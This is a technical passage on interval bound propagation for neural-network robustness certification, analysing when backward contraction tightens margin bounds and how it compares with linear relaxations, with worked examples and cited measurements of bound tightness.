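Mao and colleagues prove that the two boxes are the same for every input box exactly when, for each input and each output, all paths between them have the same sign. The sign of a path is the sign of the product of its weights. A tree meets this condition because only one path joins each input to the output, and a network with non-negative weights meets it because every product is non-negative.

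The condition is still sufficient if the network has ReLUs. To get its lower bound, forward IBP sets each hidden neuron to one end of its interval, which the neuron reaches when each of its inputs is at a particular end of its own interval. If all paths from an input have the same sign, they all require that input to be at the same end. One corner of the input box then meets all these requirements, so the bound is exact. With ReLUs the condition is no longer necessary, because a unit that always outputs zero can violate it without making the bound looser.

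Few networks meet the condition for all outputs. Mao and colleagues show that in a two-layer linear network with d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, the condition leaves only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the combined matrix W₂W₁ free. For ten inputs and ten outputs, that is 19 signs out of 100. Most networks therefore have some input that raises the margin along one path and lowers it along another. A backward pass can help only in such networks, and it does not always help there.

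### The shortfall condition

The merged margin row gives the margin as m = w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ + b, with each hₖ in [lₖ, uₖ]. Neuron k alone can move the margin by at most |wₖ|·(uₖ − lₖ), which we call its swing. The n swings add up to the width of the margin's forward interval.

Let s be the shortfall, so the forward lower bound on the margin is −s. Under the assumption m ≤ 0, the slack calculation for affine rows keeps each hₖ within s/|wₖ| of the end that makes its term smallest. This limit shortens the interval only if s/|wₖ| is less than uₖ − lₖ. Multiplying by |wₖ| gives the condition

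s < |wₖ|·(uₖ − lₖ).

In words, imposing "margin ≤ 0" narrows a neuron only if the shortfall is smaller than that neuron's swing.

If no neuron meets the condition, the last hidden layer keeps its forward intervals. The earlier layers then keep theirs too, because the forward box is already a fixpoint for all their constraints. The procedure stops without a decision, and further rounds would change nothing.

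The earlier row m = 2h₁ − h₂ + 1, with h₁ in [0, 1] and h₂ in [0, 3], has a shortfall of 2. The swings are 2 for h₁ and 3 for h₂. Only h₂'s swing exceeds the shortfall, so the backward step narrowed h₂ to [1, 3] and left h₁ unchanged.

Mixed-integer programming has used an equivalent rule for decades. *Cut-based Conflict Analysis in Mixed Integer Programming* (2024) traces it to work by Brearley and others in 1975. For a constraint a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≥ β, let A be the largest value the left-hand side can take. If aₖ is positive, the new lower bound on xₖ is uₖ − (A − β)/aₖ. The solver uses it only if it is higher than the old bound lₖ, which happens exactly when A − β is smaller than aₖ(uₖ − lₖ). When the constraint is "margin ≤ 0", written as "−margin ≥ 0", A − β is the shortfall.

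The condition also limits how far the numerical bound on the margin can rise. Suppose that the solver imposes "margin ≤ t" for some threshold t above the forward lower bound L. The slack is now t − L, and some neuron narrows only if t − L is smaller than the largest swing. For any higher threshold, the procedure stops at the forward box and refutes nothing. Therefore

best two-way lower bound ≤ L + maxₖ |wₖ|·(uₖ − lₖ).

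Two-way propagation can raise the margin bound by at most the largest swing of a single neuron, regardless of the number of rounds or the structure of the earlier layers. The twin neurons show that no smaller limit on the increase holds in general. Their forward bound is −1 and each swing is 2, so the two-way bound can be at most 1, and it approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows.

The swings add up to the width of the margin's interval, so the largest is at least 1/n of that width, and not much more if the swings are roughly equal. *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* shows in an appendix that, for n neurons with equal weights and intervals, an output limit has to remove a share of 1 − 1/n of a row's interval before any neuron in the preceding layer narrows. With 100 neurons, that share is 99%. Forward propagation has no such threshold, because tightening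 the end of an input's interval that determines an output bound always tightens that bound. The paper concludes that backward propagation is much weaker than forward propagation, and its procedure makes a single sweep from the first layer to the last.

In the equal case, the backward pass has an effect on certification only if the forward bound falls short of zero by less than 1% of the width of the margin's interval. For example, if the interval were [−4, 6], no neuron would narrow, because the shortfall is 4 and each swing is 0.1. With the same swings, an interval of [−0.05, 9.95] would meet the condition, because the shortfall is only 0.05.

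A verifier can run this test before the backward pass. The test needs only the forward intervals of the last hidden layer and the weights of the margin row, and it takes one multiplication per neuron. If the largest swing does not exceed the shortfall, the verifier can skip the backward pass without losing a certificate.

### The cut has to reach a shared value

Passing the test is necessary for a certificate but not sufficient, because narrowing the last hidden layer does not directly improve the margin bound. The forward lower bound uses the end of each hₖ's interval that minimizes its term, while the backward step cuts from the opposite end. For the twin neurons, with margin h₁ − h₂ + 1, the backward step gives h₁ ≤ 1 and h₂ ≥ 1, but the lower bound stays at −1 because it still uses h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 2.

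The bound improves only once the cuts reach back to a value that several neurons share. Here the limit on h₁ gives x ≤ 0, and because x also feeds h₂, the upper end of h₂ falls from 2 to 1. In a tree, neurons share no such value, so every cut falls on an end that the lower bound doesn't use, and the backward pass cannot help.

To travel back, a cut has to pass a similar test at every affine layer. Suppose that the backward pass cuts a hidden neuron's interval from one end and leaves a width of v. The slack in that neuron's row is then v, so a neuron j in the layer before narrows only if

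v < |wⱼ|·(uⱼ − lⱼ),

where wⱼ is its weight in this row. The part of the interval that remains has to be narrower than the contribution of a single neuron. With N equal contributions, the cut has to remove more than 1 − 1/N of the interval. A neuron that takes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image with equal weights would have to lose more than 99.97% of its interval before any pixel's interval shrank. A convolutional neuron that looks at a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has only 27 inputs, and it would have to lose more than 96.3%. Unequal weights make the test easier for the largest contributions and harder for the rest.

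ReLUs make the test harder to pass for upper limits on h, because a non-negative upper limit leaves every negative z possible. An unstable unit with z in [−2, 2] therefore keeps at least half its interval under any such limit, and a value in the preceding layer narrows only if it alone contributes more than half the interval's width. A positive lower limit can leave a much shorter interval. In the margin row, lower limits go to the neurons with negative weights.

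In an example from Schichl and Neumaier's *Interval Analysis on Directed Acyclic Graphs for Global Optimization* (2003), backward propagation narrows the intermediate intervals but not the input intervals. The problem is to minimise (4x₁ − x₂x₃)(x₁x₂ + x₃), with x₁ in [1, 2] and x₂ and x₃ in [3, 4]. Forward intervals put the first factor in [−12, −1], the second in [6, 12] and the product in [−144, −6]. The point (2, 4, 4) gives −96, so the search can ignore every point with a higher value, and the solver adds the constraint "product ≤ −96". Going backward, the first factor shrinks to [−12, −8] and the second to [8, 12]. The term x₂x₃ then shrinks from [9, 16] to [12, 16], and x₁x₂ from [3, 8] to [4, 8], but the intervals of x₁, x₂ and x₃ do not change. Schichl and Neumaier still use the narrower intermediate intervals to get better bounds on derivatives, a benefit that plain interval certification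 doesn't have.

### The absolute-value network

A network with one input and two hidden neurons shows the backward pass at its best. Let x lie in [−1, 1] and let the margin be

m = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

The two ReLUs add up to |x|, so the margin is 1.5 − |x|. Its smallest value is 0.5, at x = 1 and x = −1, so the network is robust. Forward IBP bounds each ReLU within [0, 1] and treats them as independent. This gives a lower bound of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, so it cannot certify the network.

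The shortfall is 0.5 and each swing is 1, so both neurons pass the test. If m ≤ 0, the two ReLU outputs must add up to at least 1.5. Neither can exceed 1, so each is at least 0.5. The first ReLU then requires x ≥ 0.5, and the second requires −x ≥ 0.5, or x ≤ −0.5. No x satisfies both, so one backward pass proves robustness.

With a constant c in place of 1.5, the network is robust whenever c > 1, but forward IBP proves this only for c > 2. The backward pass requires each ReLU to be at least c − 1, which gives x ≥ c − 1 and x ≤ −(c − 1). These bounds conflict whenever c > 1, so the backward pass proves robustness for every such c.

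The result is very different for a wide version of the same network. Take n separate inputs x₁, …, xₙ, each in [−1, 1], give each its own pair of ReLUs, and average the pairs:

m = c − (1/n)·[ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) + … + ReLU(xₙ) + ReLU(−xₙ)].

The true minimum is still c − 1 and the forward lower bound is still c − 2, but each swing is now only 1/n. For c ≤ 2, the shortfall is 2 − c, so the backward pass has an effect only if 2 − c < 1/n, which means c > 2 − 1/n. Then every ReLU must be at least 1 − n(2 − c), which is positive, and each pair produces the same contradiction as before. Two-way propagation therefore proves robustness exactly when c > 2 − 1/n.

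| Number of pairs n | Robust for | Forward IBP proves | Two-way propagation proves | Share of the gap that the backward pass closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c > 1 | c > 2 | c > 1 | 100% |
| 10 | c > 1 | c > 2 | c > 1.9 | 10% |
| 100 | c > 1 | c > 2 | c > 1.99 | 1% |

The forward bound is equally loose in all three rows, and for the same reason. The rows differ only in how many neurons the looseness is spread across. With a single pair, the conflict is easy to find because that pair alone must satisfy the assumption "margin ≤ 0". With 100 pairs, each can contribute a small part of the required drop in the margin, so no single pair has to take impossible values.

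A wide first layer makes the gap even harder to close. If each input is replaced by the average of d separate inputs in [−1, 1], which both neurons of the pair compute from the individual values, the true minimum and the forward bound stay the same. The backward pass now leaves the input of each ReLU an interval of width n(2 − c), while each of the d inputs contributes a width of only 2/d. For d of at least 2, the inputs narrow only if n(2 − c) < 2/d, or c > 2 − 2/(nd), so the threshold depends on the product of the two widths. If this condition holds, repeated rounds lead to an empty box. With n = d = 10, two-way propagation proves robustness for c > 1.98, and with n = d = 100, for c > 1.9998.

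These networks are artificial, and their equal weights are close to the worst case for the test. In a trained network, a few neurons may dominate the margin. The backward pass's potential gain in such a network depends on the sizes of the shortfall and the largest swing, which must be measured.

### Keeping the output scores separate

Some implementations compute an interval for each class score and subtract the intervals afterwards. This changes the forward bound and can make the backward pass look better than it is.

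In the earlier example, h lies in [0, 2], the correct class has score 3h + 1 and the wrong class has score 2h. Bounding the merged margin gives a lower bound of 1, which certifies the prediction, but bounding the two scores separately gives −3. Now suppose the correct class scores no higher than the wrong one. Then the correct class scores at most 4, so h ≤ 1, and the wrong class scores at least 1, so h ≥ 0.5. With h in [0.5, 1], the correct class scores at least 2.5 and the wrong class at most 2, which contradicts the assumption.

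The backward pass has produced a certificate that the forward pass missed, but merging the last layer would have produced it too. A fair comparison must therefore use merged margins in the forward baseline. A result by Mao and colleagues also supports this choice. They prove that a network is robust exactly when the tightest possible bounds on the score differences all exclude a wrong answer, so bounding only the differences discards no information needed for certification.

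Suppose neuron k has weight aₖ in the score of the correct class and weight bₖ in the score of the wrong class. If the two weights have the same sign, bounding the two scores separately lowers the margin bound by min(|aₖ|, |bₖ|) × (uₖ − lₖ). If the signs differ, the neuron causes no loss. In the example, the loss is 2 × 2 = 4, which lowers the bound from 1 to −3.

Neuron k's interval now narrows only if the new, larger shortfall is smaller than |aₖ|·(uₖ − lₖ) or |bₖ|·(uₖ − lₖ). The bound starts from the lower value and can rise by at most the largest of these products.

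Separate scores never give tighter bounds than a merged row over the same number of rounds. Each hidden neuron occurs only once in the merged row, so the row's contractor returns the smallest box that contains all hidden values with a margin of zero or less. The contractors for separate scores must also keep all those values, so their box is at least as large. Since contractors are monotone, the merged version stays at least as tight in later rounds.

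### Contractors that handle several constraints

The no-gain result does not hold for methods that treat constraints from different layers together. For the diamond network, solving the equations for y₁, y₂ and their sum as one system gives y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, so the exact range is [−2, 2], without any assumption about the output. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) describes a general method of this kind, optimization-based bound tightening. It minimises and maximises each neuron's value subject to many constraints at once, so it can capture dependencies that interval arithmetic ignores.

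If such a method beats forward IBP, the improvement may not come from sending information backward. To isolate the effect of direction, an experiment would have to compare the same method with and without the output constraint.

Treating constraints jointly can also take a lot of computation. In *Strong Bounds Consistencies and Their Application to Linear Constraints*, Bessiere, Paparrizou and Stergiou define two stronger kinds of interval consistency that consider combinations of constraints. They prove that enforcing either one in full is NP-hard, even if all the constraints are linear, and propose polynomial-time approximations. Single-constraint contractors avoid this difficulty by ignoring the combinations.

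### Splitting and rounding

Splitting adds a constraint, so it can let the backward pass tighten the bounds, depending on where the split is. Splitting an input's interval gives two smaller input boxes. The forward pass on each produces a new forward box, which is again a fixpoint until the solver adds the negated property.

Splitting on an unstable neuron with interval [l, u] imposes z ≥ 0 in one case and z ≤ 0 in the other, leaving widths of u and |l|. The test for hidden rows then applies to each case. If z = x₁ + x₂ with both inputs in [−1, 1], each case leaves a width of 2, equal to the width each input contributes, so neither input narrows. If z = x₁ + x₂ − 1, the interval is [−3, 1]. The case z ≥ 0 leaves a width of 1 and narrows both inputs to [0, 1], while the case z ≤ 0 leaves a width of 3 and narrows neither input.

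On the averaged absolute-value network, contraction always saves one level of splitting, which halves the number of cases. Splitting an input at zero switches off one of its two ReLUs and raises the forward bound by 1/n. With n = 10 and c = 1.5, the forward bound starts at −0.5, so forward IBP needs splits on six inputs, or 64 cases. After five splits, the forward bound is exactly 0 in each of the 32 cases, so forward IBP still fails. Two-way propagation succeeds because the shortfall of 0 is smaller than the swings of 0.1. Whether halving the cases saves time depends on the extra computation per case.

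Rounding affects the guarantee more than it affects the amount of contraction. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that interval bounds rounded outward contain the network's exact output, but not necessarily every output that a computer produces, since floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions. If the hardware can add in any order, then for some order and some input, the interval evaluation excludes a result that another order gives. An empty box therefore proves a statement only about the exact network, and a certificate with a very small margin may not hold for the deployed one. A second forward pass that adds the terms in a different order might also tighten an interval in its last digits, but this is not a gain from propagation.

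## What can be proved: convergence and comparison with linear relaxations

Even when the shortfall is small enough for the backward pass to narrow some neurons, certification may take many rounds. On the twin neurons, the number of rounds grows without limit as the margin shrinks. A linear relaxation certifies the same network in one step, but contraction can certify some other networks that the relaxation cannot.

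### Why small margins take many rounds

The twin neurons compute h₁ = h₂ = ReLU(x + 1) for x in [−1, 1], and the margin is m = h₁ − h₂ + ε for some small positive ε. The true margin is ε for every input.

Now assume m ≤ 0, which means h₁ ≤ h₂ − ε. Since h₂ is at most 2, h₁ is at most 2 − ε. Since h₁ is at least 0, h₂ is at least ε. Both neurons equal x + 1, so x + 1 must lie in [ε, 2 − ε], and the next forward pass gives both neurons this interval. Each later round trims another ε from each end, so after n rounds the interval is [nε, 2 − nε].

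The contradiction appears once this interval is narrower than the margin ε, which takes about 1/ε rounds. A margin of 0.01 takes about 100 rounds, and a margin of one millionth takes about a million.

The rotated box behaves in the same way. Let y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, with both inputs in [−1, 1]. The true maximum of y₁ + y₂ is 2, and we try to refute y₁ + y₂ ≥ 2 + ε:

- Neither y₁ nor y₂ can exceed 2, so each must be at least ε.
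- Since x₁ is at most 1, y₁ ≥ ε gives x₂ ≥ ε − 1, and y₂ ≥ ε gives x₂ ≤ 1 − ε.
- The forward pass then lowers the upper ends of y₁ and y₂ to 2 − ε, and the next round starts from there.

Each round trims ε from each end of the interval for x₂. For ε = 0.01, the contradiction again appears in round 100, when x₂ has shrunk to the single value 0 and y₁ + y₂ can be at most 2.

Two-way propagation can therefore recover losses from both the dependency problem and the wrapping effect, but slowly. Splitting the input can recover the same losses with about as much computation. For the twin neurons with ε = 0.01, forward IBP alone succeeds if we cut the range of x into 201 equal pieces, which takes 201 forward passes. Two-way propagation also takes 201 passes, with one initial forward pass followed by 100 rounds of two passes each.

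Even this slow progress requires the twin neurons to have only one input. If both compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2), with both inputs in [−1, 1], the first cut reduces the width of each neuron's interval to 4 − ε. Each input's interval has a width of only 2, which is already less than 4 − ε, so neither input narrows and propagation stops without a certificate.

Rules that stop propagation when progress is slow can also lose the certificate. Bordeaux, Hamadi and Vardi (2007), in *An Analysis of Slow Convergence in Interval Propagation*, mention the option to ignore any reduction of less than 5% of an interval's width. For the twin neurons with ε = 0.01, the first round removes 0.02 from a width of 2, or 1%, so a solver with this rule stops almost immediately. If it continued, the percentage would rise every round, because each round removes the same 0.02 from a narrower interval. Belotti, Cafieri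 and colleagues (2012), in *On feasibility based bounds tightening*, warn that a few small improvements may come before a larger one.

### How long propagation can run in general

The twin neurons are a continuous version of a standard example from constraint solving. In their later paper on integer bound propagation, Bordeaux and colleagues consider the contradictory constraints x < y and y < x, with both variables between 0 and 10⁸. Each step moves one end by one unit, so propagation needs about 10⁸ steps to empty the box. In general, the number of steps can grow in proportion to the width of the intervals, and therefore exponentially in the number of digits needed to write them. Slow convergence also occurs in practice, as in the 2007 paper's experiments on software verification, where a single fixpoint took up to 37 hours.

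Deciding whether a non-empty fixpoint exists over whole numbers is NP-complete, even if every constraint is a linear inequality in two variables, so no algorithm can avoid the problem entirely unless P = NP. The difficulty comes from rounding to whole numbers, but the values in a neural network are real numbers. For linear constraints on real numbers, linear programming decides the question efficiently.

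ReLUs may make it harder again. Bordeaux and colleagues show that a polynomial-time method for handling both linear constraints with coefficients of 1, 0 or −1 and constraints of the form z = max(x, y) would also solve the Max-Atom problem, whose complexity was open when they wrote. A ReLU is also a maximum, but one of its arguments is always 0, so the result does not apply directly to networks.

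Propagation can also continue forever, as it does on the earlier network with margin 1 − x. According to *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization* (2017), this requires a cycle in the graph that links variables to the constraints they appear in. In a neural network, such cycles come from shared neurons. A backward pass needs this sharing to gain anything, so propagation can also be slow to converge on the networks where it helps.

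Endless propagation wastes time, but in exact arithmetic it never makes contraction miss a certificate. If the box never becomes empty, the successive boxes converge to a non-empty limit box that is itself a fixpoint, so contraction could not have produced a certificate. It follows that if no non-empty fixpoint exists, the box becomes empty after finitely many rounds. The problem for a verifier is a certificate that exists but takes more rounds than the limit allows, as in the twin neurons example.

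### Computing the fixpoint with one linear programme

In optimisation, interval contraction is called feasibility-based bounds tightening. Belotti and colleagues found a way to compute its fixpoint without repeated rounds of tightening when all constraints are linear. They treat the interval endpoints as unknowns, write the inequalities that hold at a fixpoint, and use a linear programme to find the widest box that satisfies them all.

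The twin neurons show why this is faster. Both units are stable, so they simply pass on x + 1. Write x⁺, h₁⁺ and h₂⁺ for the upper ends of the intervals at a fixpoint under the assumption m ≤ 0. They have to satisfy

h₁⁺ ≤ h₂⁺ − ε, h₂⁺ ≤ x⁺ + 1 and x⁺ + 1 ≤ h₁⁺,

from the margin row, the forward step for h₂ and the backward step for h₁. Adding the three inequalities gives 0 ≤ −ε, which is false for every positive ε. No non-empty fixpoint exists, so the network is certified without a single round of propagation, however small the margin.

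Belotti and colleagues tested the idea in the optimisation solver Couenne, which normally runs up to five rounds of contraction at each node of its search. A hybrid version ran up to three rounds at each node and also solved the linear programme at every fifth node if doing so had helped at the start. On the 415 problems that every tested version solved within two hours, the total time fell from 72,095 to 44,880 seconds. But the hybrid was slower on the mixed-integer linear problems. None of the reported problem sets was a neural-network benchmark.

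The method has two drawbacks for networks. Unstable ReLUs are not linear, so the linear programme needs a relaxation of them, and it then finds the fixpoint for the relaxation rather than for the ReLUs themselves. The programme is also large, because a fully connected layer with w inputs and w outputs gives about 2w² inequalities with about w terms each, whereas the layer itself is only w equations of that length.

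A verifier that solves a linear programme can do better by applying it directly to the constraints instead of to the interval endpoints. Contraction never removes a solution, so whenever it empties the box, an ordinary linear programme over the same constraints must also be infeasible. Quite often, though, the linear programme is infeasible and contraction does not empty the box. Among the random linear systems that Belotti and colleagues constructed to make propagation converge slowly, 16 had no solution. Propagation detected 6 of these and the linear programme for the fixpoint detected 5, while an ordinary linear programme can in principle detect every linear system that has no solution.

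### Contraction and the triangle relaxation

The triangle relaxation turns a network into linear constraints, so a linear programme can minimise the margin subject to all of them at once. The twin neurons and the rotated box contain no unstable units, so the relaxation is exact for them and immediately gives the true bounds, ε and 2 respectively.

It also gives the exact bound on the averaged absolute-value network, where contraction stalls. The margin there is c minus the average of n pairs ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ), with every xᵢ in [−1, 1]. The top edges of the two triangles are

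ReLU(xᵢ) ≤ (xᵢ + 1)/2 and ReLU(−xᵢ) ≤ (1 − xᵢ)/2.

When we add them, xᵢ cancels and each pair sums to at most 1. The margin is therefore at least c − 1 for every n, which is its true minimum. Contraction proves robustness only for c > 2 − 1/n. Linear bound propagation uses the same top edges and finds the bound c − 1 in one substitution, without solving a linear programme.

Conversely, contraction can rule out cases that the triangle relaxation accepts when it inverts a ReLU. Suppose x lies in [−1, 1] and must satisfy both ReLU(x) ≥ 0.5 and x ≤ 0.3. A positive lower bound on a ReLU's output is also a lower bound on its input, so contraction gives x ≥ 0.5, which contradicts x ≤ 0.3. The triangle relaxation over [−1, 1] allows outputs up to (x + 1)/2, which is 0.65 at x = 0.3, so it accepts both requirements.

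One might object that a solver would redraw the triangle over [−1, 0.3] after reading the second requirement. The output could then be at most 0.3, and the relaxation would find the contradiction as well. But the same effect occurs in a complete network where the only requirement is the negated property. Take

m = 0.5 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(5x − 1.5), with x in [−1, 1].

The margin m is smallest at x = 0.3, where it equals 0.2, so the network is robust. Forward IBP gives a lower bound of −0.5, which does not prove this. In the backward pass, assuming m ≤ 0 requires the first ReLU to be at least 0.5 and the second to be at most 0.5. The first condition gives x ≥ 0.5, and the second gives 5x − 1.5 ≤ 0.5, or x ≤ 0.4. No x satisfies both, so one backward pass proves robustness. The triangle relaxation, with exact input intervals for both units, allows the first ReLU to reach 0.65 at x = 0.3 while the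 second is 0. Its lower bound on the margin is −0.15, so it does not prove robustness either.

The table compares the best lower bounds on the margin, allowing two-way propagation any number of rounds and thresholds.

| Network | True minimum | Forward IBP | Two-way propagation | Triangle relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin neurons, ε = 0.01 | 0.01 | −1.99 | 0.01 (positive after 100 rounds) | 0.01 |
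| Averaged absolute value, n = 100, c = 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.49 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(5x − 1.5) | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.15 |

Neither contraction nor linear programming dominates the other. Contraction's advantage can only come from the ReLUs, because linear programming is at least as strong on the affine rows.

A tighter relaxation of individual neurons would not change the last row. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) improves on the triangle by using the intervals of all of a neuron's inputs instead of only the interval of their weighted sum. This can produce exponentially many inequalities, so the method selects useful ones step by step. But both neurons in the example have a single input, and the triangle is already the tightest convex relaxation for such neurons.

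Verifiers that output checkable proofs run into the same limit of linear reasoning. When linear constraints contradict one another, a list of weights, called a Farkas vector, gives a weighted sum of them that is obviously false. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) records a ReLU deduction as a separate lemma when no such vector can justify it. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) removes the lemmas that a finished proof does not need, which shrank proofs by 37% to 82% on average, depending on the benchmark. Contraction through ReLUs can be essential, as in the example, but a verifier may also do a lot of it unnecessarily.

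The two methods also work well together. In the same example, a linear programme with the condition m ≤ 0 narrows x to [0, 1/3]. The first ReLU is then stable, and the redrawn relaxation gives a lower bound of 0.2. An experiment that alternates relaxation and contraction may therefore succeed where each fails alone, so its results give little evidence about interval contraction by itself.

### Contracting with a linear condition on the inputs

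Much of the slowness in the examples comes from handling one layer at a time. A verifier can avoid this by using linear bound propagation to rewrite the output condition as a condition on the inputs. For the rotated box, y₁ + y₂ ≥ 2 + ε becomes 2x₁ ≥ 2 + ε, which immediately contradicts x₁ ≤ 1. Zhou and colleagues build two methods on this idea.

"Relaxed clipping" contracts the input box with the rewritten condition. For a single linear condition, one pass gives the smallest box that contains every input satisfying the condition, but that box can also contain inputs that violate it. If x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1] and the condition is x₁ + x₂ ≤ −0.5, contraction lowers both upper bounds to 0.5. The new box still allows x₁ + x₂ to reach 1, although the condition limits it to −0.5.

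Complete clipping keeps the condition itself and computes the exact minimum of a neuron's linear bound over the part of the box that satisfies it. With one condition and n inputs, this takes on the order of n log n steps, mostly for sorting. With several conditions, the method improves the bound by handling one condition at a time. In the reported comparison, a round took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, while the commercial solver Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds to reach similarly accurate bounds. Linear reasoning therefore doesn't have to be as slow as a general linear-programming solver, which weakens the argument that only plain interval contraction is fast enough to be practical.

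### Testing slices of a range

Constraint solvers can strengthen contraction while still using only intervals by shaving thin slices off the ranges of the inputs and hidden neurons, as the threshold search does with the margin. A box is 3B-consistent if shaving cannot delete the lower or upper end of any variable's interval. The idea comes from Lhomme's *Consistency Techniques for Numeric CSPs* (1993).

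Shaving takes a lot of computation because every test runs contraction on the whole problem. With one slice at each end, a single pass over the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image takes 6,144 runs of two-way propagation, and doing this for each of the nine wrong classes takes 55,296 runs. Deleting one slice may allow others to be deleted, so the solver may have to repeat the pass.

Shaving can be worth the effort on systems of nonlinear equations. *Adaptive Constructive Interval Disjunction* (Neveu and Trombettoni, 2013) compares HC4 alone with a method that adds shaving and adjusts the number of shaved variables during the search. HC4 solved 21 of 26 systems within 10,000 seconds, while the adaptive method solved all 26 within an hour. But the paper also reports that shaving is rarely needed in constrained optimisation, which is closer to the task of bounding a margin.

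Shaving saves no rounds for the twin neurons. With ε = 0.01, ten slices of width 0.2 take ten rounds each, so the total is still 100. Shaving does help with the 5% stopping rule, because a reduction of 0.02 is 10% of a slice's width.

On the averaged absolute-value network, shaving gains very little. Suppose the solver restricts x₁ to a slice near 1. Then ReLU(−x₁) is 0, and the first pair contributes at most 1 instead of 2. The forward bound on the margin rises by 1/n, and the shortfall falls from 2 − c to 2 − c − 1/n. The other neurons still have swings of 1/n, so contraction deletes the slice only if

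2 − c − 1/n < 1/n, or c > 2 − 2/n.

Without shaving, the threshold was 2 − 1/n. For n = 2, shaving improves on this enough to certify every robust case. For n = 100 and c = 1.5, restricting one input lowers the shortfall only from 0.5 to 0.49, which is still 49 times the swing of 0.01, so the solver can test every input without deleting any slices. Slicing hidden neurons does not help either, because limiting one ReLU affects only its own pair.

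The solver can also nest the tests, shaving a second variable inside each slice of the first. *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020) describes this extension, called kB consistency, in which each level uses the level below to test its slices. Each additional level lowers the threshold by another 1/n. For n = 100 and c = 1.5, the solver must restrict 50 inputs at once before contraction has any effect. With at least two slices per input, it must test at least 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations to certify the network. Linear bound propagation finds the same network's exact margin in one substitution.

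## Measurements: how loose interval bounds are in trained networks

In the examples so far, hand-chosen weights determined whether contraction succeeded. In a trained network, the outcome depends on how far the forward bounds are from the true ranges, and on whether the shortfall is smaller than the largest swing of a single neuron. Researchers have measured how loose the bounds are, and we can use their figures to estimate roughly how the shortfall compares with the swings.

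### A measure of tightness

Mao and colleagues define tightness as the width of the smallest box around a network's true outputs, divided by the width of the box from forward IBP. A tightness of 1 means the forward bounds are exact, and 0.01 means they are 100 times as wide as they need to be. Computing the smallest box is intractable for large ReLU networks, so they approximate tightness by comparing how fast the two boxes grow as the input radius increases from zero, before any ReLU changes state. They checked this approximation on a small network for MNIST handwritten digits, using exact values from mixed-integer programming. The average error was at most 0.5% for radii up to 0.05, and 2.2% at 0.1.

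Before training, the bounds are very loose. For two linear layers with random Gaussian weights and 500 neurons between them, the theoretical tightness is 0.056, so the forward box is about 18 times too wide. Tightness falls with the square root of the width and exponentially with depth. With six such layers, the forward box is at least 5,700 times too wide. ReLUs raise the tightness of a wide two-layer network by a factor of about √2.

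### Networks trained without interval bounds

Ordinary training does not remove this looseness. Krukowski and colleagues proved the same exponential growth with depth for random orthogonal layers. They also tested three trained convolutional networks of different sizes on image data, and a trained fully connected network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons on 8 × 8 pixel digits. For inputs near the boundary between two classes, they compared the IBP output box with the smallest box containing the outputs of 1,000 random inputs. Sampling can miss extreme outputs, so the width of the second box is a lower limit on the true width.

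The outputs were class probabilities, so an interval of length 1 carries no information. IBP intervals reached this length at moderate radii, while intervals from affine arithmetic, which tracks linear dependencies between neurons, stayed close to the sampled box. The gap was especially large for the medium and large MNIST networks with ordinary training. The results are published as log-scale curves, which show the pattern clearly but give no exact ratios.

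In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared IBP with CROWN, a linear bound propagation method, on another ordinarily trained MNIST network. For each method, they plotted the share of images certified at each radius and computed the area under the curve, which is proportional to the average certified radius. The area was 0.73 for IBP and 3.36 for CROWN, so CROWN's average certified radius was about 4.6 times as large.

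Adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed inputs found by an attack, leaves the bounds about as loose. Mao and colleagues measured a tightness of 0.001 for a four-layer CIFAR-10 network trained this way at ε = 2/255, so its forward output box was roughly 1,000 times too wide.

### Networks trained on interval bounds

Training on IBP bounds changes the weights so that the bounds become tight. The table gives Mao and colleagues' results for the same four-layer architecture. COLT trains on tighter relaxations without IBP, IBP-R adds IBP bounds as a weak penalty, and SABR applies IBP to a small box inside the box of permitted perturbations. Complete verifiers produced the certified accuracies, so the looseness of IBP alone does not determine them.

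| Training method | ε | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified accuracy | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 81.2% | not reported | 0.001 |
| COLT | 2/255 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.009 |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.033 |
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.182 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.803 |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 69.3% | not reported | 0.007 |
| COLT | 8/255 | 51.7% | 26.7% | 0.057 |
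| IBP-R | 8/255 | 51.4% | 27.9% | 0.124 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2% | 31.2% | 0.950 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2% | 31.0% | 0.977 |

At 8/255, forward IBP bounds on the IBP-trained network are only about 2% too wide, so contraction can tighten them very little. At 2/255 they are 25% too wide, but that network has the lowest certified accuracy of the four at that radius. Tight bounds restrict which functions a network can represent, and at small radii this restriction loses more certificates than the tightness gains.

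Tightness after training depends on the radius, the depth and the width:

- **Radius.** In a three-layer convolutional network, IBP and SABR training raised tightness steadily with the radius, up to 0.98. Adversarial training barely changed it. For SABR, the size of the small box mattered more than the radius ε itself.
- **Depth.** Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP at 2/255. Tightness fell quickly up to seven layers and then rose again, while certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven.
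- **Width.** Widening a seven-layer network from half to 16 times its standard width reduced tightness gradually and improved certified accuracy on the training images, with diminishing returns.

A wider last hidden layer tends to spread the margin over more neurons, which makes each neuron's swing smaller. Wide networks may therefore not be the best candidates for contraction, even when their bounds are fairly loose.

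### Is the shortfall small enough?

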